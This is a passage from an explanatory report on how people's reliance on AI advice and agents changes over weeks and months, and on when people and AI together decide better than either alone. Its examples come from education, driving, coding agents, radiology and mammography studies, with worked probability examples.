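The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers first screened everyone with an unaided test, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes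 mainly from the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

How people used the chatbot seems to affect how well they later solved problems without it. In the repeat, 61% of the people who had the chatbot said they mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot, and those who ignored it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so these differences may partly reflect who they were. The groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in ability or effort.

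Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. Practice is a simpler explanation. The people without a chatbot had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many of the others had practised very little and could have fallen behind without losing any ability. Practice explains the reading result less well, because five questions probably don't teach anyone much about reading. Some people may also have been annoyed at losing a chatbot that did the work for them, and there was no penalty for skipping problems.

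AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. In research that Liu and colleagues cite, high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

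Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so the effect might have worn off by the evening. They also didn't measure whether people turned to a chatbot more quickly the next day, which would be a more direct sign of a new routine.

### Three sessions of credit ratings

In each of the six studies in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), people took part in three sessions. They estimated companies' credit ratings, saw the estimate of an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then adjust their own. They did this for 30 rounds, with feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been.

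With experience, people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's, even though they made them before seeing its advice. People also became more accurate and relied on the advice somewhat more. But they never deferred to it completely, and most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the AI's, according to the Journal of Management Studies. People given a human adviser stayed slightly closer to their own estimates. Repeat studies with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

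The weight of advice doesn't reflect this change in first estimates. Suppose that in the first session a person rates a company at 50 out of 100, sees the AI's rating of 80, and settles on 59. The weight of advice is 9/30, or 0.3. By the third session, the person rates a similar company at 70, sees the AI's rating, which is again 80, and settles on 73. The weight is still 0.3, but the final answer is now 7 points from the AI's instead of 21.

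People may have learned to imitate the AI, or they may have learned from feedback how to rate companies. Either would bring their first estimates closer to those of an accurate AI, and feedback alone could do so even if they never saw the AI's advice. The difference matters if the AI makes a consistent error, such as overrating companies in one industry. People who imitate the AI will copy the error, but those who learn from real outcomes could notice it.

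Either way, people get used to the machine differently here than in the fraction experiments. People whose first estimates improve need the machine less, at least while they remember what they learned.

### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three phases, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot for up to nine rounds and could change their minds. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

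Participants were 21% more accurate at detecting misinformation with the chatbot than before talking to it. But their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this decline as people getting worse at the task when their chatbots were taken away.

People also judged items alone at the start of each phase, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly. If they had lost the ability to spot fake news, they should have done worse both before and after the conversation. Instead, they seem to have got worse only at judging alone straight after using the chatbot. They may have come to expect help and stopped trying once it ended, which would resemble the skipping in the reading experiment. They may also have been bored, since the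 novelty had gone by the third phase and the final items came at the end of a long session.

The number of judgements was also small. Each person judged only four new items after each conversation, so one mistake changed their score by 25 points. All the items came from a set of 49, and a few hard ones in the last phase could have lowered the average.

Participants had little reason to keep checking the chatbot's answers. Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. They had also instructed it to persuade people who were mistaken and to reinforce the views of people who were right. Its views were therefore nearly always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed if it had started making mistakes.

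MIT News reports that the researchers labelled a fifth of the participants, about 13 people, "Dependency Developers". These people gradually moved from judging for themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. This is some of the most direct evidence of people getting used to a machine over weeks, though the researchers did not see this shift in most participants. Roughly a quarter of all participants thought they were getting better at spotting fakes while average performance after the conversations was falling.

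People later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had mostly told them the answer. The questions slowed people down at first, which Danry, one of the lead authors, describes as a trade-off between speed and effort. But the link between questions and later performance is only an association, found by classifying the conversations afterwards. A chatbot may ask more questions of people who write thoughtful replies, and those people might have learned more anyway. A fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers.

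### A month with a car that steers

Studies of drivers can measure fading attention more directly, because cameras can record where drivers look and what they do with their hands. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed 20 people on ordinary roads. Some had a car that could both stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, though the driver still had to supervise it. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

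This fits habituation better than the news experiment does, because the drivers were still using the machine when their attention slipped. But they had also had a month to learn how well the car kept its lane, and relaxing a little on an empty, straight road may have seemed reasonable to them. The trouble is that a month without a serious failure says little about rare failures. If the car makes a dangerous mistake on average once every 200 hours, someone who drives it for 20 hours in a month has about a 90% chance of never seeing one:

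$$e^{-20/200} \approx 0.90$$

Most drivers would therefore finish the month with a perfect record to go on and less attention to spare for the first failure.

### Hundreds of sessions with a coding agent

The largest body of evidence about behaviour over months comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for them. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it work without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve.

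People used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in more than 40% when they had 750. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of steadily growing trust. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

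Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be a better use of their time than pressing "approve" hundreds of times a day. It would also mean that people can give up one kind of check without paying less attention.

However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they first appear. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. After switching to automatic approval, the same person can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise even if the person is no more watchful than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or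 doing too much. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they stepped in to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, but the figures don't show how many mistakes they missed.

The rise in automatic approval also doesn't show how much any one person changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged nearly five a day for five months. Such heavy users are unusual and may have been keen to let the agent work alone from the beginning.

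Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically, the other 80% never do, and nobody ever changes. If the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, its share among the people who get that far is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 3}{0.20 \times 3 + 0.80 \times 1} \approx 43\%$$

This would produce the same increase even if no one got used to anything. It is an extreme case, though, and some users surely did change their settings. Researchers could find out how many by following the same heavy users from their first session to their 750th.

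Users also had good reason to check less often, because the agent was making fewer mistakes. Between August and December, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, though the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. The growth in the longest turns was smooth, with no sudden jumps when Anthropic released new models, possibly because people need time to discover what a better model can do or to think of harder work to give it.

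### Americans who became less willing

While programmers were giving an agent more freedom, a panel of Americans was moving the other way. Researchers at Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien surveyed the panel six times, about two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?* reports that participants rated on a four-point scale how willing they were to let AI do each of eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* adds that they also reported how much they trusted their favourite AI, how useful and how creepy they found it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions.

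WRKdefined's podcast summary, *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, evidently reports results from the same panel. Over ten months, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Their willingness to delegate personal tasks fell markedly, but it held fairly steady for professional writing. Throughout, people who trusted AI more were more willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to it.

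WRKdefined concludes that people were calibrating their trust in AI and not simply getting used to it. The decline in willingness counts against the idea that familiarity always makes people hand over more, but it can't show on its own that people's trust came to match what AI can do. Someone who stops asking a chatbot to write birthday messages may have found its messages poor, or may have decided that a friend deserves a message they wrote themselves, however well the chatbot writes.

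About half of the panel dropped out. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007 people in the first wave and 514 in the last. Ehrhardt gives 434 for the last, perhaps because of stricter rules about whose answers to include. Dropout could make willingness seem to decline when it hadn't. For example, if average willingness started at 2.5 and ended at 2.3 among the 514 who stayed, but would have ended at 2.7 among the 493 who left, there would have been no decline in the panel as a whole. Dropout could also hide part of a decline, if people who had come to like AI less no longer wanted to answer questions about it.

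The people who stayed in the panel were fairly similar to the original group. The share who used AI remained at 76% or 77%, and the average age rose from 38.7 to 40.4, about a year more than the passage of time would explain. This makes it less likely that dropouts greatly distorted the results, but people who left may still have changed their views differently from people of the same age and AI use who stayed. The panel was also not representative of Americans, because the researchers deliberately recruited mostly people who already used AI.

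Other surveys over months also disagree. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* found that ChatGPT use by 222 Dutch students fell significantly over eight months. But in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) found that the share of students and staff at a German campus who used AI daily rose from 52.4% (11 of 21 people) to 95.7% (22 of 23) in about six months. Some of the people in the last survey had not taken part in the first. The number who described the same sequence of work (thinking about a problem, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then working on the result) also rose, from three to nine.

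A clear rise in use across a country can hide a decline among existing users. Rutgers University reports that a growing share of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that share includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

### Doctors on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of skill loss, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI for finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. After the AI arrived, they used it for some examinations but not others.

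In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The researchers suggest that doctors who had got used to the AI became less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

The study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class it as correlational evidence. Critics point out that the centres also became much busier, with 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The doctors may have missed more because they were tired or rushed. The patients also differed between the two periods, and some of the fall could be because fewer of the later ones had adenomas.

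In the examinations with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but no higher than the 28.4% before they had AI. Trials have generally found that this kind of AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. If it helped here too, something else was probably lowering detection with and without it. The workload or the mix of patients could have changed. The doctors could also have become worse at searching, which would affect examinations with AI too, because the doctor still steers the camera and the AI can only mark what the camera shows.

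Even if the AI caused the whole fall, three months seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may have looked less hard after weeks of waiting for the AI to flag things. If so, telling them about the fall might be enough to reverse it, while a lost skill would need retraining. Tracking each doctor's detection rate over several months without AI would help to show which had happened. MIT News overstates the study's findings when it says doctors got worse at detecting cancer on their own.

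### Why programmers and the panel moved apart

The coding data and the US panel seem to contradict each other most directly, partly because they cover different kinds of task. Programmers mostly want code that works and can test whether it does. Anthropic itself warns that people may be slower to hand over work in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. In the panel, willingness held up for professional writing, where people mostly want the job done, but fell for personal tasks, where doing it themselves may be part of the point. The two sets of results agree better without the panel's personal tasks.

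Improving products could explain the programmers' behaviour but not the panel's. Chatbots also got better between September 2024 and July 2025, yet the panel members became less willing to hand tasks to them. Either they didn't notice the improvement or it didn't address their reasons for holding back.

The two sources also differ because Anthropic recorded what people did, while the panel reported what people said they would be willing to do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most research on delegation examines intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in decisions with real consequences. People may tell a survey that they prefer to write their own emails but still ask a chatbot for a draft when they are tired.

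Selection could also make the results differ. The coding figures for 750 sessions include only people who liked the agent enough to use it hundreds of times, while the panel kept surveying everyone who would still answer, including people who had lost interest in AI. If the panel had reported only on people who used AI several times a day, its results might have been closer to Anthropic's.

Changing a setting also differs from losing vigilance. A programmer who turns on automatic approval makes a deliberate choice that may then apply to every later session, so a single decision can look like months of steadily increasing reliance. The drivers who took their hands off the wheel probably made no such decision. Their attention slipped gradually, and some might have denied that it had. A company could undo the programmer's change by restoring the default setting, but reminding drivers to pay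 attention may not work for long.

To help distinguish more efficient supervision from habituation, researchers could plant the same kind of error in an agent's work at users' 10th and 750th sessions and compare how often they caught it. If experienced users let the agent work alone but caught the error just as often, they would have found a more efficient way to supervise it, but if they caught it less often, they would have become habituated. None of the long-term studies described here did this.

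### Can one figure answer the question?

No single number of days or sessions is defensible, first because people use AI tools at very different rates. The coding data count sessions, and some users reached 750 in less than five months, while someone who starts five a week would need almost three years. Hours of use vary just as much. Anthropic later reported that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, a person gets as much practice in a month as someone who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day gets in more than eight months.

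Counting in sessions wouldn't be enough, either, because nobody knows where the rise will stop. Suppose reliance starts at $R_0$ and approaches a final level $R_\infty$, with the remaining gap halving every $h$ sessions. After $n$ sessions, it is

$$R_n = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,2^{-n/h}$$

Even if the rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% over 750 sessions reflects real changes in individual users, those two percentages aren't enough to determine how long half of the change takes, because that depends on where approval levels off. If it levels off at 42%, half of the change happened in about the first 217 sessions. If it levels off at 60%, half took all 750 sessions, and if it levels off at 80%, half will take about 1,280.

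Reliance may also never settle at a final level. A new model, a bad failure or a changed default can restart the process. This might have happened to Felix at Andon Market, whose AI manager switched to newer models during his first months in the job. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls for long-term research on whether people keep the same limits on an AI's authority after seeing it succeed or fail.

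People can put less effort into unaided work after fifteen minutes with a chatbot that gives them answers. Drivers supervised a partly automated car noticeably less after a month. It is unproven whether experienced doctors lose skill within three months. For personal tasks such as writing to a friend, people became less willing to use AI over ten months as they became more familiar with it.

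## Do people and AI decide better together than alone?

People who use an AI's advice usually decide better than they would have alone. Complementarity is a higher standard, which requires the person and the AI together to decide better than whichever of them does better alone. As AI improves, the better one is increasingly often the AI.

### The condition for complementarity

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent.

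| Who is right at first | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% |
| Only the AI | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% |
| Only the person | 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% |
| Neither | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% |

If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, only the 38% of questions on which they disagree can make a difference. Say the person sides with the AI in a share $s$ of the disagreements where it is right and a share $t$ of those where it is wrong. Their final accuracy is then

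$$0.56 + 0.24\,s + 0.14\,(1-t)$$

Someone who sides with the AI in 70% of disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, scores 77%. That is better than they would do without advice, but worse than the 80% the AI would score alone. Someone who sides with the AI in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong scores about 82%, which beats the AI alone and so counts as complementarity. Picking the right answer whenever either of them has it would give 94%, because both start with a wrong answer in the other 6% of cases.

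To beat the AI, the person has to correct more of its answers than they spoil:

$$0.14\,(1-t) > 0.24\,(1-s)$$

They must therefore overrule the AI at more than 1.7 times the rate when it is wrong as when it is right (0.24/0.14). Beating their own unaided score is much easier. They could do so even by settling each disagreement with a coin toss, because the AI is right in most of them.

The 46 doctors who answered questions about skin disease with an AI's help scored 82.6%, but their results imply that the AI alone would have scored about 85%. They probably didn't overrule the AI selectively enough to beat it. When they and the AI disagreed, they were about 1.8 times as likely to overrule it if only they were right as if only the AI was right. But the results also imply that the AI was right in about 2.6 times as many of these disagreements as the doctors were, so to beat it they would have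 had to be more than 2.6 times as likely to overrule it when only they were right.

The possible gain also shrinks if people and AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the person in the example is right on only 35% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, but still on 70% overall. The share of questions that only the person gets right then falls from 14% to 7%, and the best possible score falls from 94% to 87%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory around this overlap between human and AI knowledge.

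### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The loss came from decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or picture, the average gain was 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each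 made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

It also mattered who was stronger. The combination beat both alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people using the same interface and an equally accurate AI did two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
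| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could appear without any difference in judgement. Suppose a person mostly sticks to their own answers, siding with the AI in 40% of the disagreements where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. If the person alone is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, together they score 83.2%, better than either alone. If the accuracies are reversed, the same behaviour gives 78.2%, which is worse than the AI's 80%, because a person who is reluctant to switch misses more correct answers when the AI is the stronger of the two.

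### What changed with newer models

Most of these experiments used AI older than today's chatbots. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) warned that the 2024 results predated the most advanced models and varied widely between experiments.

An October update largely answers the first objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, included only experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20. Better models had not removed the loss, but the review accepted only peer-reviewed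 papers, so many of the experiments probably used outdated models.

Experiments that divided the parts of a task between people and AI had better results than experiments that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future research, because the experiments may have differed in other ways. They also tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of their findings are likely due to chance.

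Trials with doctors fit the overall pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 hardly improved their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, scoring 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

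Later trials found clearer benefits for doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care in a second trial, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of this kind in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and also found no consistent advantage over AI alone, though they consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

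### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) examines in unusual detail why experts gain so little from AI help. In its experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays on their own and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

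The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own assessments towards them, closing about 18% of the usual gap between the two. Yet on average they became no more accurate, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. An uncertain prediction should do no harm to someone who knows how to use it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined it with their own view. The model that best fitted their answers was

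$$\text{final log-odds} = 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds} + 0.26 \times \text{evidence from the AI}$$

where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the AI's evidence is roughly how far its prediction lies, in log-odds, from the condition's usual frequency. For someone who combined the two perfectly, both weights would be 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

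They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts the probability at 40% because of a faint shadow, and the AI also gives 40% based on the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 40%, because the AI has added no new information. But the formula counts the AI's 40% as a second piece of evidence for the condition, because it is higher than the usual 20%, and moves the radiologist up to about 47%. Giving the AI more weight would make this particular mistake worse.

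Someone who combined both sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the AI alone offered most of the possible improvement. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

### Five years of scans for lung clots

Radiologists in hospitals may learn to use an AI better than they can in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Across about 117,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

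They rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether they learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully. The AI's interface also improved over the period, which could have made its findings easier to confirm.

The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. The stable death rates are somewhat reassuring, but they are only a rough measure of diagnostic accuracy, because many patients survive a missed clot and others die of something else. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have been relying on the AI too much or too little.

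### Dividing the cases

A hospital could stop asking experts to combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should decide each case. They looked most closely at airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient.

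If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but never more than about half. Most of these should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases to minimize the total cost of mistakes would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having radiologists read every case.

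This was a calculation, and no hospital tried it. It considers one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones that were difficult for the AI.

A later experiment did test such a division, though with members of the public. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50%, people who saw it were right 62% of the time, so they had knowledge or search results that the AI lacked. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by copying it. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the statements it was confident about, and gave people the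 rest.

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and AI worked better than leaving them all to either one, a result called complementarity. But hardly any of the gain came from people and AI working on the same statement. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

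People in this experiment also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason than the radiologists. They took its estimates about as seriously as they should have, but greatly overrated their own information. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves. The remedies would differ, since telling overconfident people how good the AI is would not correct their view of themselves.

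### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The largest trial of dividing work between doctors and an AI took a more cautious approach. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of the trial, in which about 106,000 women had either this standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read each of the others, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

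Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the trial's main result, 12% fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (82 compared with 93), but that difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that radiologists could do much less reading without missing many more of these cancers.

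The trial compared two ways of organizing radiologists, and the AI never decided a case alone. The trial therefore can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than the AI would have done without them. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of marking them.

### When the AI becomes much more accurate

As an AI improves, a person has fewer of its errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. In the table below, the person is still right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. The last column is for a person who overrules the AI in half of the disagreements where it is wrong. It shows the largest share of the disagreements where the AI is right that they can also overrule without the pair doing worse than the AI alone.

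| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Best possible together | Right answers they can afford to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 94% | 29% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 98.5% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 1.2% |

With a 99% accurate AI, the person must be almost certain before overruling it, and even perfect judgement would add only 0.7 points.

Doctors who used the AI to diagnose lung disease from tissue samples were close to this position. They corrected at most 27 of the AI's 120 errors, so to beat it they would have had to reject fewer than 27 of its 5,144 correct diagnoses, or about one in 190. Still, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the AI's help multiplied the doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 compared with working alone.

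In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a newer AI would affect their fact-checkers. They kept their measurements of how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, but replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
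| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but their contribution would fall from more than two percentage points to less than half a point. On most of the statements left to them, they would be only slightly better than the AI. If people had the final say every time, they would make about 34 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the AI alone.

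These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024, which nobody has tested. The researchers also checked 20 of the new model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that the answer key was itself wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them, so the model is probably more accurate than the table suggests.

### Should a person stay in the decision?

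One argument for keeping a person involved in decisions is that they know things the AI doesn't. The radiologists had this advantage because they used clinical histories that the AI hadn't received. But a hospital that gave its AI the same histories could lose much of the reason for involving a radiologist. The argument is stronger for things that nobody writes down, such as a doctor's impression that a patient won't come back for a second test, although the doctor could also tell the AI and let it decide.

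Accountability is a reason to keep a person involved even if that person is no more accurate than the AI. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation from someone who can be held responsible. Companies that offer medical chatbots to patients have mostly kept clinicians involved. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes systems in which clinicians review the conversations and a doctor must approve any prescription. One company, Alan Health, has a doctor rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

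But someone can be accountable for an AI's decisions without making each one. A doctor who has no time to check the AI's output will mainly be someone to blame, and the hospital can instead answer for the AI as it does for its laboratory equipment.

Rare failures are the best reason to have a person review an AI's decisions, at least when those failures could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers. In 2,000 cases, the reviewer will prevent one error and cause about 20. If all the errors are equally serious, the reviewer does far more harm than good. But the review is worthwhile if the prevented error would have killed someone and each error the reviewer causes leads only to an unnecessary scan.

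The reviewer must also still be paying attention when a rare failure occurs. In experiments where researchers planted errors, people accepted many of them. Drivers also supervised a partly automated car less after a month. People are more likely to notice a gross failure, such as a report on the wrong patient's scan, than a subtle error in a plausible diagnosis. Reviewers who rarely make decisions themselves may also lose the skill they need to step in. The Swedish screening programme reduced this risk by having a radiologist read every mammogram, although this meant the AI saved less time than it could have.

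When decisions have a right answer, the case for giving a person the final say on every one weakens as the AI improves. That case is already weak where the AI is much more accurate, its errors are no more harmful than the person's, and the person has no information that the AI lacks. Other decisions depend on preference, such as a patient's choice between a longer life and fewer side effects. An AI may predict both outcomes better than any doctor, but it can't be more accurate than the patient about which one the patient prefers.

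## What changes when a group takes advice from a machine?

Hospitals, courts and companies often give hard decisions to several people, so that if one person is wrong, the others can outvote them. This works only if people make different mistakes, and they may start making the same ones if they all consult the same AI.

### Five people and one AI

Suppose five people vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

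$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 84\%$$

Now suppose all five always follow an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each person becomes 10 points more accurate, but they all vote the same way, so the group's accuracy falls to 80%. The loss is smaller if each person copies the AI on only a random half of the questions. Individuals are then right 75% of the time and the majority about 83%.

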